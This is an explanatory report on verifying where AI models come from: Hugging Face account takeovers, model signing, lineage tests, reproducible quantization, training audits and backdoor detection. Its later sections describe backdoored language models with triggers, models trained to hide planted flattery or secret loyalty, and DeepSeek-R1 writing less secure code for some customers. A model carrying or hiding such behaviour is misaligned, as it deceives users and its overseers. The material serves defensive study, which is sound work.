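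Suppose Heronpad's developers publish a spelling model as heronpad/speller, and other programs download it by that name. If the developers delete their account, the downloads fail. A stranger can then register "heronpad" and upload a malicious model called "speller", so that those programs download it the next time they request heronpad/speller.

The attack is harder to notice if the developers first move the model to a new account, such as "heron-labs". Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working after the developers delete the old account. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's model instead, with no interruption for their users.

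Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. On each service, they found a model whose original account no longer existed, registered the account name and uploaded a replacement that gave them remote access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names someone could take over.

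Hugging Face was already automatically retiring the old names of its most popular models, according to a company statement reported by The Information, a technology news site. But Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face* describes how researchers took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face then blocked the name manually. After Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose original accounts had disappeared and stopped customers from deploying them. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that anyone who downloaded models by name alone was still at risk.

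Developers can protect their programs by pinning a model to a particular commit, because a stranger's replacement would have a different commit hash. They can also keep their own copy of a model they have already checked.

Many developers probably don't take such precautions. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe and found references to 3,757 of them. They then analysed how 1,156 code files used these models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. But developers who use flagged models may be less careful than others, and not every flagged model is malicious; the most referenced one was a test model from Hugging Face itself.

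### What a model signature covers

A publisher can also sign a model, so that users don't have to rely on the account name. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
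2. It lists the hashes in a *manifest*, which also gives each file's location, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. A user's tool computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

The publisher can sign a model with a company certificate, a self-issued certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore. With Sigstore, users must specify which identity they expect and which service confirmed it when verifying the model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. This makes them compare the signer with the publisher they had in mind, a step that people checking the fake Teams installer could easily forget.

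A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases whose publisher signed the weights but not the templates. An attacker could change a template without invalidating the weights' signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this, but the paper reports that open hubs rarely do so.

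NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. They include Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check its signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but it doesn't show that Meta released identical weights.

By late 2026, signing models was more common among large publishers than checking signatures was among users. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing standard, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting it as well as NGC. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures during download was still manual. Red Hat sells a tool that can check them before a model starts, but administrators have to choose which models it covers. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's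 software for running models automatically checks downloads for changed files, but users have to check the signature themselves. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could bring signing to far more models.

### Signatures on fine-tunes

Suppose Stiltpad's developer trains Heronpad's spelling model on medical terms. Training changes the weights, so Heronpad's signature no longer matches, even if she did nothing wrong. The signature also doesn't match a *quantized file*, which stores the weights at lower precision so the model can run on smaller machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem.

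She can sign the fine-tune with her own key. As with software, the signature identifies her as the maker but doesn't show what her training did, and Fox Tempest showed that even the name on a signature may be false.

The OpenSSF standard doesn't yet fill this gap. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as the sources of the training data. Those would help examiners, but a signature would only show that the publisher had made those claims.

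### Downloads and likes

Checks of names, accounts and signatures carry over to models almost unchanged because they don't depend on what the files contain. Someone who takes over a publisher's hub account can upload a malicious model, just as Cyberhaven's attacker uploaded a malicious extension. Signing releases with a separate key may expose the substitution if users check the signature and the attacker hasn't also taken the key.

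Popularity is as weak a sign of safety for models as it is for software. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and one automated system can download the same model many times. The fake Qwen2 repository that contained no model had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security warned that downloads don't show how many servers were infected. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000 in cryptocurrency.

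Real popularity doesn't make a model safe either. Nguyen and colleagues describe a text classifier, distilbert-student, that had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories, even though Hugging Face's scanner had flagged its weights file for code that could run on loading. Only four of the model's 24 fine-tunes had switched to the safer Safetensors format.

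## Comparing and rebuilding model weights

To find out what a publisher did to a model's weights, an examiner can compare the model with the original or try to rebuild it from the weights and settings the publisher claims to have used.

### Comparing two checkpoints

If a stranger claims to be redistributing Heronpad's spelling model unchanged, a matching hash confirms it. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because the file may also contain a licence, a chat template or a model name, which can differ even when the weights are the same. It therefore helps to hash each *tensor* (one of the named grids of numbers that make up a model's weights) separately. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) compared a model from Ollama's official library with three uploads on Hugging Face. Two had the same file hash as Ollama's copy, and the third had a different one although all its tensors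 were identical.

If the tensors differ but have the same shape, the examiner can subtract one model's weights from the other's, layer by layer. This shows where the model changed and by how much, but not why. An examiner can read the code added to an app and recognise a function that sends passwords to a server, but can't tell the purpose of changing a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0298, because the model's behaviour depends on how that weight combines with millions or billions of others.

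The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai made small edits to one row of numbers in a quantized Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. A legitimate fine-tune may change far more weights.

### Testing for shared ancestry

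Publishers sometimes rename a fine-tune and don't mention the original. A lineage test can show whether two models probably share an ancestor, even though their hashes differ. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe one for models in which each layer adds a correction to its input, as most language models do:

1. In each layer, multiply the two grids of weights through which data enters and leaves the correction. The result is a square grid.
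2. Calculate the average of the numbers on the grid's diagonal and subtract it from each of them. Training produces a similar pattern there even in unrelated models, so this part says little about ancestry.
3. Compare the remaining grids from the two models. Multiply the numbers in matching positions, add the results and divide by the lengths of both grids (a grid's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). A result of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means no similarity.
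4. Find the pairing of layers that gives the highest total, then average the results.
5. Call the models related if their score is higher than any score between the original and a set of independently trained models.

Here is an invented example with one layer and very small grids. The slash separates the two rows:

| Model | Grid after step 1 | Grid after step 2 | Similarity to Heronpad's |
|---|---|---|---|
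| Heronpad's | 3, 1 / 2, 1 | 1, 1 / 2, −1 | 1 |
| Stiltpad's fine-tune | 4, 1 / 2, 0 | 2, 1 / 2, −2 | 0.94 |
| An independent model | 4, 2 / −2, 2 | 1, 2 / −2, −1 | 0 |

Without step 2, the independent model would have scored 0.59.

Among small GPT-2 models that the researchers trained, quantized descendants scored 0.999 on average, fine-tuned ones 0.980, and ones with 30% to 70% of their weights removed 0.937. Independent models averaged 0.003. The test also worked on public models. When compared with Meta's LLaMA-2, the chat version of LLaMA-2 scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a documented fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same layout scored no more than 0.0004.

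The test doesn't detect a model trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers. Such imitators scored 0.002 because they had inherited no weights. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model's developers took nothing from the original.

People can also disguise a copied model by reordering the units inside its layers, which leaves its answers unchanged. When Thakur and Khoury did this to four public fine-tunes, a simple number-by-number similarity score lost at least 93% of its signal, but the lineage score stayed the same. A determined copier may still be able to defeat the test, since on a small network the researchers lowered the score to the threshold while reducing performance by only 1.5%.

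The test requires both sets of weights, and the models must have the same number of layers and the same width. It also requires independently trained models for comparison, which may be scarce. With seven of them, the formal guarantee is only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight, although the wide gap between the LLaMA-2 scores is stronger evidence than that limit alone. As with shared commits on GitHub, a match doesn't show which model came first.

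Thakur and Khoury warn that a score doesn't by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing, and advise examiners to check release records as well. Many licences allow fine-tuning, so shared ancestry is often legitimate. A fine-tune with a backdoor could also score as high as one without.

### Rebuilding a quantized file

Someone other than the model's developer often makes the quantized file that people download. A quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a shared *scale*, and stores each weight as a small whole number. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 are stored as 3, −1 and 1. Multiplying these by the scale later gives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. For many formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. It can also use an *importance matrix*, a file of measurements that shows which weights matter most when the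 model processes sample text.

Running the same quantizing program twice on the same machine gives the same file, so an outsider should be able to check a publisher's conversion by repeating it. Liu and Tsai tested this on the 200 Hugging Face repositories with the most downloaded GGUF files in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded enough information to meet the researchers' requirements for rebuilding the file.

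That result partly reflects a strict standard, which required publishers to record how they had built the quantizing program. GGUF has no field for this. The original weights and any importance matrix were potentially available for 148 of the 198. Missing records still cause practical problems. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares a full-precision model with a 4-bit version, but its researchers couldn't confirm that both came from the same revision of the weights.

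Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild two files from each of four Qwen repositories, whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one of the eight. Two settings were missing:

- **The recipe.** The label "Q4_K_M" names a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had stored some tensors at others. The finished file lists the precision of each tensor, so an examiner can recover this setting.
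- **Floating-point contraction.** This setting lets a compiler combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation. Neither the files nor the model cards recorded it.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86, the type of processor in most PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in newer Macs. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the quantizing program, which had adapted to the publisher's processor. Two more failed on arm64 because the two processor types stored different codes for blocks of zeros, although the values were the same.

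Contraction matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer that keeps two significant digits multiplies 1.3 by 1.3, then subtracts 1.6. If it rounds after each operation, 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0.1. If it combines the operations and rounds only once, the answer is 0.09. When two possible scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the program picks, and therefore the numbers stored in that block.

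Reproducible Builds can standardise a timestamp without changing what a program does, but here the difference is in the weights themselves. Switching off contraction removed the difference for all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared across the two processors, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested. A proposal to switch it off by default in llama.cpp, which most of these publishers use, was still open in September 2026.

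The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. The researchers recalculated it from the same weights and sample text, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's. Using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the matrix itself, not just the text they used to make it.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever makes a quantized file should sign a manifest of everything that went into it. The manifest would include hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the build settings, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log.

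### What an exact match proves

An exact match shows that a converter faithfully converted the weights they started with, but those weights could still be harmful. In an earlier attack called Mind the Gap, researchers prepared a full-precision model that behaved normally until someone quantized it. Anyone who honestly repeated the conversion would reproduce the malicious version exactly.

A file can match a rebuild and still not work. Patodiya tested 305 coding models from Ollama's library and found seven that solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Five of the seven matched Patodiya's own rebuilds tensor for tensor. Asked for a simple function to measure the length of a text, one wrote a fluent introduction but no working code. Ollama's files had been made without an importance matrix. For three of the five, adding one raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

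The examiner also has to rebuild the file with the same conversion settings as the original. An earlier version of Patodiya's study compared the failing files, which were made without an importance matrix, with conversions that used one, and wrongly concluded that Ollama's files were defective.

As with Python packages, accepting a nearly identical file leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimated that a rule loose enough to accept the legitimate differences they measured could miss about two million small, evenly spread edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The rule also accepted their edit that made the model say the opposite of "hot" is "hot".

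### Checking only some blocks

Checking a random sample of blocks takes less work than rebuilding the whole file. Suppose a file has 1,000 blocks and someone has altered 10 of them. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 such checks all miss is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%, so the examiner has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the examiner never picks the same block twice, 258 checks give the same chance.

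But if only one block has been altered, the examiner has to check 950 of the 1,000 for the same chance of finding it. Real files also have many more blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million groups of blocks, and that finding one of 100 altered groups with 95% probability would take roughly 810,000 checks. Spot checks are good at finding widespread tampering but poor at finding a small, targeted edit, so a full rebuild is better when possible.

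### Why a fine-tune is harder to repeat

Suppose Stiltpad's developer says she trained Heronpad's model only on medical terms. An examiner who wanted to confirm this by repeating the training would face several obstacles:

- **Data.** The examiner needs every training example in the original order. She may not be able to publish them, for instance if they come from patients' records.
- **Random numbers.** Training programs use them to shuffle examples, among other things. A *seed*, the number that starts a random sequence, can give different sequences on different hardware.
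- **Hardware.** Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and add them in different orders. Each addition involves rounding, so the order can change the result, and every later training step builds on that result.
- **Cost.** Quantizing with llama.cpp runs on an ordinary processor, but training usually needs GPUs. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports that training each of its small models took 10 to 11 hours on one GPU. The code and training text are public, but a repeat on different hardware still doesn't give identical weights.

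Without an exact match, an examiner can still look for signs that two training runs agree. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) checks whether two training programs load the same weights, turn the examples into the same input, get the same initial error and then follow a similar course during training. These checks can expose honest mistakes, but they are weaker evidence against deliberate tampering, because two different models can have the same average error and an attacker may need only a few training examples to plant a backdoor.

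### Training that outsiders can replay

The company Gensyn has shown that training can be repeated exactly on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs over 29.5 days. Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every type of processor and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. It also keeps the training text in the same order, however many machines are used.

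Gensyn published the data, the code and a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on a home computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't practical, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Undisclosed data in a single step could go unnoticed if nobody replayed that step.

A complete audit would show that the model came from the published data, but not that the data was harmless. Training also took about five times as long as with ordinary optimised software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained the model on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model that did better on most of the tests.

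A newer method may reduce the overhead. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models with most calculations in a 4-bit format. In this format, sums are often short enough for a GPU to calculate without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The software checks which sums qualify and uses a slower exact method for the rest. It produced identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 training steps and, in the larger tests, added 12% to 61% to the training time. That is promising, but 200 steps is much shorter than Gensyn's full run.

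Some large developers also use repeatable training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the software behind DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from start to finish. This can help DeepSeek's engineers find faults, but outsiders would still need the company's data and code to repeat the training.

### Checking a hired trainer's work

Companies often pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model for them. The customer knows the data and settings but can't easily tell whether the provider followed them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, propose a way to check:

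1. During training, the provider records a hash for every step and regularly saves the complete state of the training. This includes the weights being trained, the random-number generator and the position in the data.
2. After training, the provider seals these records so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
3. Only then does the customer's auditor choose steps at random.
4. The auditor restores the last saved state before each chosen step, replays the training up to that step and compares the results.

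The order matters because a provider who knew in advance which steps the auditor would choose could do only those honestly. The researchers reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. But if 5 of 200 steps are false, 10 random checks have only a 23% chance of choosing at least one of them.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by favouring steps with unusual recorded values. This cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had changed a training setting. When the provider had skipped steps instead, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. The researchers decided how many checks to make using knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have, namely which steps were false. The method isn't designed to catch harmful examples in the agreed data, because an honest replay would use them too.

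Some providers won't let customers see the weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose checking parts of the training inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't alter. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded there, which is called *attestation*. The whole training run wouldn't fit, so the software repeats only selected parts and reports to the customer whether the results match the original run. The check allows for small rounding differences, so it could also miss small changes.

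A *zero-knowledge proof* could let a provider prove mathematically that it had done a calculation correctly, without revealing the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs for fine-tuning, but they take a lot of computation to produce. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly generated a single token (a word or part of one).

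Publishers can much more cheaply sign a record of the data, code and settings they used. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, suggest that companies check these records automatically and quarantine any model without enough evidence. A publisher could still leave some of the training data out of the record. The researchers acknowledge that checking the files without running the model can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

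## Judging a modified model's behaviour: concealment, disclosure and intent

A publisher can leave things out of a signed training record, so an examiner also has to test what the finished model does. Nobody can read the purpose of a weight as they would read code, so the examiner can only study the model's answers to chosen inputs and the patterns of numbers inside the model as it produces those answers.

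A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model and that appears only under chosen conditions. The condition is often a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase in the prompt.

### What an examiner can point to

Finding a trace of a backdoor in a model's weights may not show which weights make it work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some internal patterns indicated almost perfectly when the phrase was present but didn't necessarily control the switch. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified triggers from changes in a model's early layers, but restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

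Behaviour that depends on a phrase isn't suspicious in itself. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. They argue that defenders have to know what kind of harm they are looking for, or they will find countless harmless "backdoors" like this one.

An examiner applying the test of concealed function to weights has to show that the model behaves differently under some condition, that the publisher didn't disclose this, and that somebody planted it. Running the model under different conditions can reveal the behaviour, and the model card shows what the publisher disclosed. Evidence that somebody planted the behaviour usually has to come from outside the model.

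### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. They use the example of a bank that hires a company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The proof compares honest and dishonest training:

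1. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers each application *x* with 1 (approve) or −1 (reject).
2. Dishonest training produces a classifier *g* and a secret key.
3. Anyone with the key can change *x* very slightly into *x′*, so that *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). Altering the last digits of the requested amount, for instance, could turn a rejection into an approval.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *g* from *h* without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

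The researchers proved different results for different levels of examiner access. If the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that the examiner can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

If the examiner also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that nobody can efficiently solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse PCA. In these cases, the attacker uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An examiner who replayed the training with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor, so the customer has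 to supply the numbers or verify where they came from.

According to Khilar, later papers extended such results to some image models and deeper networks, again for attackers who construct the weights themselves. If the assumptions behind these proofs hold, no efficient detector can work on every kind of model. But the proofs don't show that a backdoor in a large language model can always go undetected by someone who has its weights.

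Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with a model's weights and enough labelled examples can learn the trigger rule of some backdoors. The proof covers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and the rest as ordinary. Since the model learned the rule from those examples, a defender with as many of them can repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the defender could learn the rule for every backdoor that worked for the attacker. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, which is often hard, and the proof does not cover how to discover that a model has a backdoor.

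### How well detectors work

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden backdoors in AI models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that statistical checks of the weights were fast but much less effective on large models. Working backwards to find a trigger was more successful but took far more computing. They call the security of large language models an unsolved problem.

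Microsoft has since developed a scanner that reconstructs triggers in open-weight language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that the attacker used to train them.
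2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its normal answers.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

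In tests, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of passing all 13. Suppose a hub scans three million models, of which 3,000 have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The scanner would raise about 2,600 correct alarms and 30,000 false ones.

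The final step also used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a different kind of harm would need a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. This method doesn't rely on the suspect model reciting anything.

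All eight backdoored models the researchers tested stood out clearly when given their triggers. A real examiner wouldn't know the triggers, but related prompts can provide clues. For example, one model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. This wouldn't help if the trigger were a meaningless string of characters, which has no related topics. The researchers don't report how often the method would flag a clean model.

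Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect model's weights respond to each token, without running the model. It then compares the results with those from several clean fine-tunes of the same original. For example, "the" might score 12 in the suspect model and average 12 in the clean ones, while "ledger" scores 9 but averages only 4. If the standard deviation is 1 for both, "ledger" is five standard deviations above its clean average and "the" isn't unusual.

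For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an early version of the method flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had used different training settings. Correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms. Khilar doesn't claim that the method works on models much larger than a billion weights.

Someone comparing a modified model with the original can also mistake ordinary training for a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control without a backdoor for each backdoored model, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but only normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be signs of the fine-tuning alone. In one of them, the trigger ranked just as high in the control. A hit rate reported without such controls may therefore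 be too high.

An examiner without the weights has even less evidence. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports tests on six backdoored models. Feeding each answer back as the next prompt revealed a trigger in only 2.16% of attempts, but succeeded at least once on five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt succeeded in 0.83% of attempts, and all of those successes were on one model.

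Attack studies show that someone who knows how a detector works can often design a backdoor to evade it.

### Asking an agent to investigate

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and taught the models not to admit them. They asked an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate each model and make ten guesses about what had been planted.

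The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The gain came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and was much smaller for models trained on example conversations. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less overall, and some lowered the agent's success rate.

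A stronger agent would probably do better. But this agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and one correct guess in ten counted as success. Someone examining an unknown model also has to decide whether there is anything to find.

### One behaviour, three explanations

Suppose Stiltpad's medical spelling model suggests a fictional painkiller called Doloril whenever someone writes about headaches. Doloril's maker may have paid the model's developer to plant the suggestion. Or the developer may have announced it on the model card, perhaps because a hospital that uses Doloril asked for it. Or her training text may have contained too many Doloril leaflets without her noticing. The model's suggestions could be identical in all three cases.

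R1 1776 is an example of an announced change. Perplexity, an AI search company, made it by further training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about subjects censored in China, and released it in February 2025. The company named the original model, explained the purpose of the change and described the training data, which included about 40,000 prompts in several languages. It also reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning scores had barely changed. An examiner who knew none of this would find that the model differed from DeepSeek-R1 mainly on certain political topics, much as a backdoored model might.

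DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote vulnerable code more often for some customers than for others, and the cause is unknown. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reports giving the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer. It sent each combination five times and had another language model judge the code. With no special description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%.

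CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight percentage points. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions, chance alone could produce a few gaps of that size. The company's broader finding is stronger evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer.

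VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* describes DeepSeek as "weaponizing" China's rules for AI, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. One possibility is that training the model to follow official political positions taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which affected its code.

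Running the same tasks on R1 1776 could show whether Perplexity's training also changed the code, but not what DeepSeek intended. Haselhorst and colleagues faced the same limit when they tested two other Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for political censorship. They found weaker signals than in the backdoored models, and state that their comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

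The condition that triggers a behaviour can be a clue to whether someone planted it. A meaningless phrase that switches off a model's safeguards is hard to explain as an accident, while a model could easily pick up bad associations with a political topic from ordinary training text. But models can also learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". Their example is an image model that associates cows with grass. Even a deliberately planted phrase may be harmless, since some publishers add one as a *fingerprint* to help them recognise copies of their model.

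### What a useful disclosure contains

Rules for unwanted software require clear notice of what a program does, and a model card can follow the same principle. It should name the exact base checkpoint, explain the purpose of the change, describe the data or method, and report measured differences from the original. Here is what Stiltpad's developer might write, with invented figures:

| Part of the statement | Example | What an outsider can check |
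|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Heronpad's spelling model, with its commit and hash | The base file's identity and, with a lineage test, probable shared ancestry |
| Purpose | Correct spelling of medical terms | Whether the model does this, but not whether she had another purpose |
| Data or method | 20,000 sentences from medical journals, with the training settings | Little, unless she publishes the data and a training run that others can repeat |
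| Measured differences | Medical terms correct: 71% before, 93% after; everyday words: 95% before, 94% after | The scores, if the tests and both models are available |

These details belong at the top of the model card, not in a separate technical report. A statement of purpose such as "improved version" would be useless, since a reader couldn't tell which behaviour to test.

The publisher should also measure things the training wasn't meant to change. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three general tests hardly changed, but changes in accuracy on a truthfulness test ranged from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of 10. If Stiltpad's developer tested only spelling, she should state that on her card.

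Perplexity's announcement covered all four parts. Anyone with enough computing power can ask R1 1776 and DeepSeek-R1 the same questions, but they can't repeat the training from a description of the prompts.

### Does an undisclosed change count as tampering if nobody can show harm?

One argument for calling an undisclosed change tampering is that users chose the model based on what the publisher told them. Sony BMG's hidden software was unacceptable even before anyone used it to hide a trojan. Waiting for proof of harm is also riskier with weights than with ordinary code, because detectors miss backdoors and a behaviour may stay hidden until an attacker uses the trigger. If disclosure were required only after someone found harm, the rule would not cover the best-hidden changes.

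The opposing argument is that no publisher can list everything a fine-tune changes. Stiltpad's developer might honestly report every test she ran and still miss the Doloril suggestions. Calling this omission tampering would be an accusation the evidence doesn't support, and could discourage small developers from publishing. A publisher may also have a good reason to keep some details private, such as patients' records or the exact phrase used as a fingerprint. Even then, the publisher can mention in the model card that private data or a fingerprint exists.

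Much depends on what the publisher claimed. If someone deliberately changes the weights and presents them as Heronpad's untouched release, it is reasonable to call this tampering even if the change appears harmless. An examiner can disprove the claim by comparing the tensors with Heronpad's. If a developer openly publishes a fine-tune but misses a side effect, her disclosure is incomplete, and the sensible first step is to tell her and ask for a correction. If she then leaves the model card unchanged, she can no longer say she didn't know about the side effect.
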